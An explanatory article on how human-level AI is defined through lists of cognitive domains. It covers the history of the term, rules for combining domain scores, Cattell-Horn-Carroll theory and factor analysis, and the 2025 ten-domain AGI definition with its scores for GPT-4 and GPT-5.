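# Defining Human-Level AI by Domains: How Lists of Abilities Are Drawn Up and What They Include

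## What does it mean to define human-level intelligence by a list of domains?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the breadth of human intelligence, rather than a program that does one thing, such as playing chess. A common short definition is "human-level in all domains". Some researchers have tried to make that phrase testable by writing a domain-based definition. They list the domains, which are areas of ability such as reasoning, memory or vision, and compare the system with people in each one.

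Whether current AI counts as AGI is disputed. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with the release of its Astra model on September 3, 2026. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a Scientific American article published that month, Musser pointed out that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago and still falls short of others. People who agree on all of Astra's test results could therefore still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

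"Human-level in all domains" is not a useful definition because it doesn't specify which domains, which humans, or how well the system must perform. Suppose a system translates between fifty languages but keeps no memory of yesterday's conversation. It would fall short of human level on a list that includes retaining new experiences, but not on one limited to language and reasoning. At translation, it is far better than a typical adult, who may speak only one language, but may be worse than a professional literary translator. "Level" might mean doing as well as the median person in the comparison group, or as well as nearly everyone in it.

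Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, takes the complaint further and concludes that "human-level intelligence" is only "a sociological comparison" and cannot define anything. Majumdar's reasons are that people differ by culture, education and access to tools, and that nobody has agreed on a standard set of tasks or on a way of adding abilities together. Majumdar also argues that people are not general in any formal sense, since they do well on the tasks their surroundings prepared them for but fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a machine.

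The complaint about vagueness is fair, but it is a reason to make the definition more specific. Majumdar proposes that anyone who claims AGI must name a family of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. The point about human limits is a weaker objection, because a definition that uses people as the standard only needs them to be good at a known range of things.

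### Where the wording comes from

The earliest known definition of AGI does not list any domains. It comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about the danger of new arms races. The paper described machines that would equal or outdo the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and take the place of human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. Gubrud's examples were jobs and tasks: running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, planning a battle. The machines had to be able to replace people in such work, but they did not have to be conscious or have any competence irrelevant to their use.

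Shane Legg came up with the same term independently in 2001 and suggested it to Ben Goertzel, who used it as a book title, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. The book came out in 2007. In its opening chapter, "Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", Pennachin and Goertzel wrote of software that can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains", which is a modest requirement. They gave chess, game-playing, languages, mathematics and rugby as examples of a single area, but did not offer these as a list to test against. They also granted that human intelligence "is not all that general". For instance, most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract, but much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation.

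The "all" comes from definitions of superintelligence, a more ambitious idea than human-level AI. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people "in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom's later and better-known definition, which Fitch used as the starting point for an interview with him in *Letter from Utopia*, is an intellect far above human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". For machines that merely match people, Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, required only common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan "across a wide range of natural and abstract domains".

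"Human-level in all domains" takes its level of ability from the definition of a human-like machine and its breadth from the definition of a superhuman one. This is a stricter requirement than the early writers on AGI had in mind. Musser describes a similar shift in current usage, with people saying AGI when they mean superintelligence, and treats level and generality as separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

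One can also avoid the word "all" by defining generality negatively. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of a later collection on the field, Wang and Goertzel call general intelligence a capability "not restricted to any narrow collection of problems or domains". This definition needs no list of domains, but without one an examiner has no specific abilities to check.

### The four parts of a domain-based definition

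A definition that a stranger could apply must include a list of domains, a human standard, a threshold in each domain and a rule for combining the results.

The list of domains comes first because everything else in the definition depends on it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) names ten domains, adapted from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. Burnell and colleagues also name ten domains, but their list differs. For example, it includes attention and social cognition, while the list in *A Definition of AGI* includes speed.

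The human standard is the person or group that the system has to match. Hendrycks and colleagues choose a kind of person, "a well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues want to test a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, giving them the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI system. Bostrom's 1998 wording compared machines with the best human brains, and a system could easily match the average adult while falling far short of that standard.

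The threshold is how close a system must come to the human standard. If the standard is a measured sample of people, the threshold can be a percentile. Burnell and colleagues distinguish between a system that beats the sample's median in every domain, which matches at least half of the people in it, and one that reaches the 99th percentile in every domain, which matches almost anyone.

The combining rule turns the separate domain results into an overall judgment of whether a system has human-level intelligence, and it is the part of a definition that readers most easily overlook. An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a definition lists only reasoning, perception and memory, and its human standard is a sample of a thousand adults. A system's score in each domain is the percentage of those adults it outperforms, and the threshold is 50. Two systems take the tests.

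| | Reasoning | Perception | Memory | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98 | 95 | 20 | 71 | 20 |
| System B | 62 | 58 | 60 | 60 | 58 |

If the rule is to average the scores, System A leads by 11 points and both systems pass. If the rule is to use the lowest score, System B leads by 38 points and System A fails. The test scores are the same in both cases, but under an average, System A's high reasoning score makes up for its low memory score. The geometric mean (here, the cube root of the product of the three scores) penalizes a weak domain less than the lowest-score rule does, but it still puts System B ahead, by 60 to 57.

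Changing the other parts of the definition can affect the result just as much. If memory is removed from the list, System A wins under every rule. If the threshold is raised to 60, System B fails in perception. If the thousand adults are all university graduates, System B might fail in all three domains, because it scores close to the median in each.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, took the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had given OpenAI's GPT-5 and combined them in several ways. The ordinary average was 58% (Hendrycks and colleagues give 57%), the geometric mean was 16%, and the harmonic mean, which weak domains pull down even further, was 0%. Most of the difference came from GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories. The 16% also depends on the tiny constant that Fourati substituted for this zero, since a geometric mean that includes a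 zero is itself zero.

Fourati objects that an average can make a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. This is true of partial scores. But Hendrycks and colleagues cap each domain at ten points, so a system can total 100 only by getting full marks in every domain, and then every averaging rule gives the same result. The choice of rule affects only how far from 100 a system appears to be.

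A definition can also keep the results for each domain separate. Burnell and colleagues propose a cognitive profile instead of a total score. It shows where a system falls within the range of human results in each domain, so readers can see its weak spots. Anyone who wants to call the system AGI still needs a rule, even if it is only that no domain may fall below the human median.

### Domains, tasks, occupations and subjects

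A domain here is an ability, such as memory, that people use in many different activities. Booking a flight is a task that draws on several domains, because the person has to remember the dates, read the fares, plan around a connection and use the website. An occupation, such as travel agent, is a set of tasks that someone is paid to do. A subject, such as chemistry, is a body of knowledge that people can learn.

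The difference affects what testers can conclude from a result. If a system fails to book the flight, they can't tell from the failure alone which ability was missing. A system that succeeds may have worked around a weakness, for instance by writing down everything it would otherwise forget. Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately because such "compensatory strategies" can let a system complete a general task. Predicting performance on tasks from ability scores is also uncertain. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long jobs, but they acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish how the ten abilities on their list relate to real-world performance.

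Published lists still mix these categories. Hendrycks and colleagues treat mathematics as a domain of its own, worth 10% of the total. They treat chemistry as a topic within science, which is one of five parts of General Knowledge, so it shares 2% with physics and biology. Burnell and colleagues place legal, medical and financial knowledge under memory. They use the word "domain" for subjects like these and call their own ten entries "cognitive faculties", so the word has different meanings in the two papers.

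Writing about AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) uses "domain" even more loosely. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe a group of nine benchmarks as covering "web navigation, scientific research, software engineering, and customer service domains". Web navigation is a type of task, and the rest are lines of work. There is nothing wrong with testing any of them, but a score across such a list cannot be read as a score across abilities. A list with separate entries for reasoning, mathematics and chemistry counts reasoning at least three times, because mathematics and chemistry also require it. Lists of subjects also have no natural stopping point, since someone who adds chemistry has no obvious reason to leave out geology.

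Some definitions deliberately measure AI by the economic work it can do. The expert surveys that Bostrom reports, for example, asked when a machine could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Others look at how efficiently a system learns or uses its resources. Pennachin and Goertzel proposed the term "efficient intelligence" for intelligence achieved with severely limited resources, and the AGI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent machine would have read far less than a person has.

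### Jagged profiles

Most of these choices matter because AI systems perform better in some domains than in others. Researchers call a system jagged when it is far above human level in some domains and far below it in others. In results that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces the word "jagged" to a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants used AI on realistic assignments. The AI substantially improved their work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between these tasks a "jagged technological frontier". *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects several ways other researchers have since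 extended the idea: larger models that do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, accuracy that declines when a model spends more steps reasoning, and performance that collapses beyond some level of problem difficulty.

Unevenness between domains is the main concern for a domain-based definition, but unevenness within a domain is also a problem. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* notes that a model can answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one, and that a small change in phrasing or formatting can be enough to change whether the answer is correct. A single score for "reasoning" averages over these differences, so the examiner has already combined results within the domain before applying the definition's stated rule for combining domains.

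People are uneven too, but *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that competent adults notice their weaknesses and make up for them. A student who procrastinates and gets a D on a midterm, for example, works harder afterwards. Similarly, a language model that keeps failing to produce valid chess positions could write code to check them with chess software it has already loaded, but current models are poor at this kind of self-correction. On this view, jaggedness counts against a machine partly because its mistakes are hard to predict from what it does well.

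Fourati points to the long-standing finding that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. A single number therefore loses less information about a person than about a machine with jagged abilities. In the invented example, System B's average and lowest score are 2 points apart, so it makes little difference which one the definition uses. The choice matters much more for System A, where the gap is 51 points.

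## How does psychology arrive at a list of mental abilities?

Psychologists drew up their lists by giving many different tests to large groups of people and looking at which scores rose and fell together. People who do well on tests of one ability tend to do well on tests of others, a pattern called the positive manifold. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. But some scores are more closely related than others. Vocabulary scores, for instance, predict reading comprehension better than they predict mental rotation, the ability to picture a shape from another angle. Each broad ability on a psychologist's list is a name for a group of tests whose scores are closely related.

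Researchers find the clusters with factor analysis, a statistical method that explains correlations among many test scores by a few underlying dimensions, or factors.

### A worked example

Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a large group of adults. Two test knowledge (vocabulary and general information), and two test reasoning (number series, and matrix puzzles in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern). The scores correlate as follows, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

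| | Vocabulary | General information | Number series | Matrix puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| General information | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Number series | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Matrix puzzles | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

The psychologist first tries to explain the table with a single factor. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If the factor is all that two tests have in common, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. With the best single factor here, every test has a loading of about 0.71, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between every pair. That is too low for the two knowledge tests and too high for vocabulary and matrix puzzles.

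So the psychologist tries two factors, one for the knowledge tests and one for the reasoning tests. To produce a correlation of 0.7 within each pair, every loading has to be the square root of 0.7, or about 0.84. Vocabulary and number series correlate at 0.4, which unrelated factors could not produce, so the factors must correlate with each other. The predicted correlation between a knowledge test and a reasoning test is 0.84 × 0.84 × the correlation between the factors. This equals 0.4 if the factors correlate at about 0.57, and with that value the two factors reproduce the whole table.

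The last step is to explain the 0.57, which the psychologist can do by putting a general factor, g, above the other two. If knowledge and reasoning each have a loading of about 0.76 on g, the product is 0.57. Each test then correlates with g at about 0.63, so g accounts for 40% (0.63 squared) of the differences between people's scores. The part of knowledge or reasoning that is separate from g accounts for another 30%, and the remaining 30% is specific to the individual test, including luck on the day.

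Adding g doesn't improve the fit, because two correlated factors already reproduced the table. We therefore can't tell from the table whether g corresponds to anything real. We also can't tell how strongly each factor loads on g, because only the product of the two loadings has to be 0.57. Reasoning could have a loading of 1, which would make it statistically identical to g, while knowledge had a loading of 0.57.

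The result also depends on which tests the psychologist chose. Without the matrix puzzles, a single factor reproduces the three remaining correlations exactly, with loadings of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.48. This looks like a knowledge factor that number series measures poorly, so reasoning drops off the list even though nobody's ability to reason has changed.

### From one factor to three levels

Charles Spearman, who first noticed the positive manifold in 1904, proposed a model with a single common factor. Every test measured this factor, g, plus something specific to that test. In 1938 L. L. Thurstone gave a wider range of tests to college students and found seven "primary mental abilities", including word fluency, spatial visualization and associative memory. He at first treated them as unrelated, which failed for the same reason that two unrelated factors fail in the example. Later researchers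 reconciled the two models by placing Spearman's factor above Thurstone's in a hierarchy, as Kyllonen recounts in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, a chapter for the OECD.

Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, instead split general ability in two. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve new problems for which learned knowledge and habits are not enough, and crystallized ability is the use of knowledge and skills already acquired. Some of the evidence for this split doesn't depend on factor analysis. Fluid reasoning peaks earlier in life and then declines, while crystallized ability holds up with age. Scores for the two have also risen at different rates across generations. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on matrix puzzles, but only 2 or 3 points in half a century on vocabulary and mental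 arithmetic. John Horn, a former student of Cattell's, added abilities such as visual processing, auditory processing and speed, which brought the model to eight broad abilities with no g above them.

John Carroll's *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) reanalyzed 460 sets of test results collected over almost a century, far more data than any earlier work had covered. Carroll arranged the factors in three levels, or strata, with narrow abilities such as memory span at the bottom, eight broad abilities in the middle, and g at the top. The computation was systematic, but Carroll also had to decide whether factors from different studies, which used different tests and names, were the same ability. Kyllonen calls these judgments "informed but subjective".

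Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines the Cattell-Horn model with Carroll's. McGrew (2023) gives an insider's account of the merger in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*. A 1986 meeting in Dallas between Horn, Carroll and the test author Richard Woodcock led to a new edition of the Woodcock-Johnson test battery, organized around the Cattell-Horn model. In 1997 McGrew published a synthesis of that model and Carroll's. Two years later Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a joint name, mainly so that teams working on two test batteries for the same publisher could talk to each other. McGrew compares it to an arranged marriage. Both men were soon annoyed that people took the name to mean they agreed. Carroll believed in g, while Horn thought it was a statistical abstraction. McGrew now recommends using the plural, "CHC theories".

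### The CHC broad abilities

Kyllonen's comparison of the models lists 16 broad abilities in CHC, and so does *Giftedness*, a 2026 review. The table below lists 17 because researchers have since split long-term storage and retrieval into two abilities, learning efficiency and retrieval fluency.

| Broad ability | What it covers | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Solving unfamiliar problems | Finding the rule behind a set of geometric figures |
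| Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) | Vocabulary and common knowledge; the crystallized ability of earlier models | Naming pictured objects |
| Domain-specific knowledge (Gkn) | Expertise that most people do not share | Answering questions about a trade |
| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Mathematics a person has learned | Working out a sum on paper |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | Literacy skills | Spelling |
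| Short-term or working memory (Gsm, Gwm) | Holding information in mind and using it | Repeating digits backward |
| Learning efficiency (Gl) | Storing new information so that it lasts | Learning the names of cartoon characters |
| Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Bringing words and ideas to mind quickly | Listing words in a category for one minute |
| Visual processing (Gv) | Picturing and manipulating shapes | Recognizing a design after a rotation |
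| Auditory processing (Ga) | Telling sounds apart and combining them | Blending separate syllables into a word |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Doing easy mental work quickly | Circling the two matching numbers in each row |
| Reaction and decision speed (Gt) | Responding quickly to a signal or simple choice | Pressing a button when a light comes on |
| Psychomotor speed (Gps) | Moving quickly | Tapping a finger |
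| Psychomotor abilities (Gp) | Coordinating and controlling movement | Following a moving target by hand |
| Olfactory abilities (Go) | Smell | Recognizing an odor |
| Tactile abilities (Gh) | Touch | Identifying an object by feel |
| Kinesthetic abilities (Gk) | Sensing the body's position and movement | Repeating an arm position with eyes closed |

Shorter versions of the list are common. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (2025) lists about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, while *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* (2025) lists nine and more than 100. Much of the difference comes from the last few rows of the table. Carroll thought movement, touch and smell fell outside the study of cognitive ability, and Kyllonen marks only seven of the 16 abilities as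 part of the Woodcock-Johnson cognitive tests.

The long version still has gaps. It doesn't list attention as a broad ability, though Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind count it as a domain. *How do we measure attention?* (2021) points out that CHC theorists mention attention under fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed, and so treat it as a property of several systems. Some researchers also want to add emotional intelligence, which psychologists had hardly begun to study when Carroll finished his book.

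### How many abilities do the data support?

The number of broad factors has grown as researchers have analyzed more tests. In work Carroll published in 2003, 16 Woodcock-Johnson tests yielded eight broad factors and 29 tests yielded nine. McGrew and Carroll then began analyzing 46 tests from the next edition, taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. Carroll died that summer, and McGrew finished the analysis in 2022, finding ten broad factors.

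The changes between these analyses resemble the worked example. Carroll's ninth factor, labeled "language", was vague and rested mostly on one test of writing speed. The larger set had more tests of spelling, reading and writing, and a clear reading and writing factor appeared. Two picture tests moved from the visual factor to the learning factor once the set included stronger tests of spatial ability. The factors also depended on the choice of model. Processing speed split into two factors in McGrew's main model, but McGrew had to merge them in two other models of the same data.

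This does not make the abilities arbitrary, since eight of the factors in the 46-test analysis closely matched ones Carroll had found with fewer tests. But researchers can only find factors for abilities they have thought to test. Wendy Johnson wrote that "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it", a remark Kyllonen quotes. Johnson helped develop a rival model with verbal, perceptual and image-rotation factors beneath g. It fits some datasets slightly better than CHC, but Johnson didn't think either model had found the mind's natural divisions.

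Other psychologists think that CHC lists too many abilities. Kyllonen summarizes the objections that Canivez and Youngstrom, Wasserman and others raised in a 2019 special issue of *Applied Measurement in Education*. One complaint is that CHC theorists add abilities with little justification and need to replicate them with tests from outside the Woodcock-Johnson battery. Critics also object to how the theory treats particular abilities. Wasserman, for example, thinks the existence of mathematical prodigies is a reason to rank quantitative ability higher than a branch of fluid reasoning. The critics also found the theory weak at explaining anything or making testable predictions, and saw little evidence that it helps schools identify and teach children with learning disorders.

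The most serious objection to scoring abilities separately is that g accounts for so much of the variation in scores. In McGrew's own results, once g is removed, a listening test called Oral Comprehension has a loading of only 0.14 on comprehension-knowledge, the ability it is meant to measure. That loading explains about 2% of the differences in people's scores on the test. Picture Vocabulary has a loading of 0.65, which explains about 42%. A broad ability can therefore be real even though some of its usual tests barely measure it after g is removed.

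Defenders of CHC have answered some of these criticisms. One complaint was that CHC lumped recalling facts together with producing ideas, which researchers addressed by separating learning efficiency from retrieval fluency. Critics also called the theory circular because test authors used it to design the Woodcock-Johnson tests and then used results from those tests to confirm it. McGrew, who worked on the tests, accepts that this was fair in the early years but considers it moot now. The best evidence McGrew cites is a study of more than 3,900 people that combined data on 66 tests from six batteries and supported the CHC classification of all but one test.

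That is good evidence that the classification holds beyond one battery, but it is less independent than it looks. McGrew also reports that CHC became the basis for designing and interpreting most major intelligence tests, and tests built to measure these abilities will tend to fall into these groups. The objection about g also remains, since a test can belong to the right group and still measure mostly g.

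### Is g a cause or a summary?

Mathematically, any table in which all the correlations are positive will yield a general factor, so finding g adds nothing to the discovery that the tests correlate. Psychologists disagree about why they correlate. Some think g is a real feature of each person's mind or brain that helps or hinders them on every test, while others think it only summarizes a pattern across people. Carroll leaned toward the first view but conceded that g might be a "mathematical artifact".

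Kovacs and Conway take the second view. If John has a better vocabulary than most people, he is probably also better than most at mental rotation, but that does not mean he uses the same ability for both. Brain damage can impair spatial abilities while leaving verbal abilities intact, or the reverse, which would be hard to explain if both depended on a single ability.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how a general factor could appear without a general ability. Imagine that each of the four tests in the worked example draws on ten small, independent mental processes, all equally important. The correlation between two tests is then the fraction of processes they share. The two knowledge tests need to share seven, the two reasoning tests seven, and each knowledge test needs to share four with each reasoning test. Eighteen processes are enough:

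- Eight processes each serve three of the four tests, with two for every possible set of three.
- Three serve only the knowledge tests, and three serve only the reasoning tests.
- Four serve one test each.

These processes produce exactly the same correlations as before, even though none of them contributes to all four tests. A psychologist who analyzed the results would still find a g that accounts for 40% of the differences in scores on each test.

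Kovacs and Conway are more specific in their own account, process overlap theory. They identify the overlapping processes mainly as executive functions, the abilities that direct behavior toward goals, such as keeping instructions in mind and ignoring distractions. People need these for every kind of test, while verbal or spatial processes matter mostly for tests with verbal or spatial content. The theory also treats executive functions as a bottleneck. Someone who loses track of the task will fail a vocabulary or mental rotation item however good their verbal or spatial skills are, whereas in Thomson's model strength in one process makes up for weakness in another.

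A bottleneck would explain why test scores correlate more strongly among people of lower ability. It also fits experiments by John Duncan and colleagues, in which people watched two streams of letters and digits and had to switch between them when a sign appeared. Nearly everyone with a fluid IQ below 85 ignored the sign, and almost nobody above 100 did. Those who ignored it could still repeat the instruction afterward, so they had understood it.

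Kovacs and Conway (2019) compare g to socioeconomic status, which summarizes things like a person's income and education but does not cause them. They also cite a simulation in which other researchers generated test scores according to process overlap theory, with no general ability, and found that a standard model with a strong g fitted the scores well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that g is a cause.

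It isn't evidence against g either. Kovacs and Conway acknowledge a mathematical result showing that statistics alone cannot distinguish sampling models like Thomson's from models with a real g. Supporters of g can also argue that brain damage affects only the more specific abilities beneath it. Arthur Jensen, a leading g theorist, denied that g was a mental process and proposed that it reflected the speed of mental operations, which could affect every ability. Kovacs and Conway reply that the proposed physical bases of g explain too little, since one of the most promising, the integrity of the brain's white matter, accounts for about 10% of the variation in g. Another g theorist welcomed their theory in a 2016 reply, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory*.

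Psychologists also disagree about whether g is the same thing as fluid reasoning. Kovacs and Conway cite a review of 14 studies in which the two correlated at between 0.93 and 1. In McGrew's data, fluid reasoning had a loading of 0.83 on g, lower than comprehension-knowledge at 0.89. A definition of general intelligence could reasonably give reasoning much more weight than the other abilities if the first result is right, but McGrew's result doesn't support doing so.

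Whether g is a cause matters less for a list of domains than for a total score. Horn, Carroll, and Kovacs and Conway all accept broad abilities, and Kovacs and Conway are willing to treat those as causes of test performance. If g is only an index, a total score is a weighted sum, and someone has to justify the weights. The total can still be stable. Kovacs and Conway cite evidence that different sets of tests yield identical general factors if each set is diverse enough. People can therefore agree closely on who scores well overall even if they disagree about which abilities belong on the list.

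### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The list best known outside academic psychology is Howard Gardner's, which he drew up without factor analysis. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), he proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, naturalistic, for recognizing plants, animals and other natural things. His criteria included whether brain damage can destroy an ability while sparing others, whether there are prodigies in it, and whether it has its own course of development. He argued that the intelligences are largely independent of one another.

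The positive manifold is the main evidence against that independence. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested the claim by giving 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. They found a strong general factor that was substantially related to the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests. It was more weakly related to tests that depended more on movement, the senses or personality, especially the bodily-kinesthetic tests. Gardner objected that the tests drew on language and logic whatever they were meant to measure. That could inflate the correlations, but Gardner's supporters would need their own tests to show that it did, and they have not produced a set in which the intelligences are independent of one another.

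Gardner's evidence from brain damage shows that people use partly separate processes for language and for space, which Kovacs and Conway also believe. People who are good at one are still generally more likely than others to be good at the other, and the evidence does not show otherwise. Gardner's list of candidate abilities overlaps with CHC more than the dispute suggests. Carroll placed musical discrimination under auditory perception, and the full CHC list includes bodily coordination. Gardner's social and personal intelligences have no established place in CHC, although the proposed addition of emotional intelligence would cover part of them.

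## How does the ten-domain definition of 2025 work, and what did it find?

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published the most detailed attempt to turn CHC theory into a definition of AGI. The co-authors included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the CHC theorist Kevin McGrew.

Under the 2025 definition, an AGI at least equals a well-educated adult in both the versatility (breadth across domains) and the proficiency (depth within each domain) of its thinking. A system earns points for specific abilities, and the maximum score of 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

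### The domains and their points

Each of the ten domains is worth 10% and consists of narrower abilities with their own points. The last column gives the CHC abilities the authors name as the closest match.

| Domain | Parts and points | CHC abilities |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | Comprehension-knowledge, domain-specific knowledge |
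| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | Reading and writing |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | Quantitative knowledge |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | Fluid reasoning |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combinations of these 2 | Working memory |
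| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or layout 3 | Learning efficiency |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | Retrieval fluency |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generating images and video 3, visual reasoning 2, spatial scanning 1 | Visual processing |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgment 1 | Auditory processing |
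| Speed | Ten timed abilities, such as reading, arithmetic and reaction time, 1 each | Processing speed, reaction and decision speed, and partly psychomotor speed |

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally because they don't know which ones matter most for a machine. Fluid reasoning predicts people's scores on other tests, which might justify giving it more weight, but they say this correlation may not hold for AI systems.

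The weights inside the domains are less neutral. A system gets four points for transcribing clear and noisy speech as accurately as people do, the same as for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements) and four times as many as for planning. The paper explains a few of these choices. For example, visual working memory is worth twice as much as the other kinds because the reading and hearing tests already cover some working memory for text and sound.

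### What a system has to do

Many of the sample tasks are easy for people. One general knowledge question is whether it usually takes longer to make a sandwich or bake a loaf of bread. One reading and writing task is to count the r's in "raspberry". In a theory of mind question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and carries it to the cashier. The chips inside are moldy, and the system has to work out that Mary probably doesn't know this.

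To test long-term memory storage, an examiner teaches the system something, such as an invented cipher, a phone number, a limerick or the plot of a 3,000-word story. The examiner then gives the system two days' worth of other experiences and asks about the material in a new session. Some tests use a week's worth of experiences instead. In one, the user tells the system to sign formal emails one way and emails to a partner another way, and a week later the system has to do so without a reminder.

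Memory retrieval includes tasks such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in one minute. It also includes questions with false premises. For example, a system asked how Napoleon won his South African campaign should answer that there was no such campaign.

The tasks for vision, hearing and speed are more varied:

- drawing Abraham Lincoln touching his toes while George Washington does chin-ups
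- picking out the same shape after a rotation
- deciding whether the nonsense words "snud" and "snit" rhyme
- closing all the tabs in a browser window, one at a time, as fast as possible

Some tasks are much harder. The mathematics domain includes competition-level algebra and geometry, along with multivariable calculus. A working memory test called the dual n-back presents a stream of images and a stream of sounds, and the system needs to score 85% at reporting when an item matches the one two steps earlier in the same stream.

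### How the list departs from CHC theory

The list follows the 17 CHC broad abilities closely. Eight of the domains correspond to one broad ability each, general knowledge combines two, and speed draws on three. Hendrycks and colleagues drop the other four, which are smell, touch, the sense of the body's position, and the coordination of movement, because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". The speed domain still includes one motor skill, moving a virtual mouse quickly.

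*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) gives a simpler account, in which Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory abilities from an older list of 16. That would leave ten, but the six would have to include reaction speed and psychomotor speed, which the 2025 paper links to its speed domain.

The definition departs further from CHC inside the domains. In the reasoning domain, Hendrycks and colleagues match deduction and induction to narrow abilities in CHC, but give no match for theory of mind, planning or adaptation, which together are worth four of the domain's ten points. Adaptation means working out an unstated rule from feedback and dropping it when it stops working. In the retrieval domain, all six kinds of fluency have a CHC counterpart, but hallucination does not. Hendrycks and colleagues include it there because they see it as a failure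 to retrieve knowledge accurately.

These are sensible things to test in an AI system, but Hendrycks and colleagues offer no factor analysis showing that avoiding hallucinations belongs in the same domain as listing uses for a pencil. So the century of research behind the theory supports the names of the domains better than it supports everything in them.

### How grading works

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of setting a fixed exam. A human grader judges whether a system can do the tasks, and may use whatever tests are best at the time. The rules on tools vary by task. For example, a system can search the web to answer questions about current affairs, but not when the grader is checking for hallucinations.

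Many of the points depend on scores on existing benchmarks. To get the point for planning, a system must score at least 90% on two planning benchmarks, though a grader could still decide that this isn't enough. For arithmetic, a score above 95% on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, is enough for full marks if the system hasn't memorized the answers and can handle small changes to the questions.

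The human standards also come from existing work. For example, the authors base the standard for transcribing speech on published human error rates. They did not give the whole set of tasks to a new group of people, so they have no total human score to compare with an AI system's.

The rules for partial credit differ between abilities. Science covers physics, chemistry and biology, but a system gets full marks for being proficient in any two. In visual perception, it gets two points for one of five skills and needs all five to get four points. Visual reasoning has no partial credit. A system has to score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests whether it can read the hands of a clock.

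An all-or-nothing rule can hide a lot of progress. One of the five benchmarks, SPACE, tests spatial reasoning. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), an essay by Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, and Laura Hiscott, reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 43.8% on part of SPACE, while GPT-5 scored 70.8%. People average 88.9%. GPT-5 had closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and people, but it still got zero for visual reasoning.

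### The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these scores are a record of where AI stood in 2023 and 2025.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half of culture |
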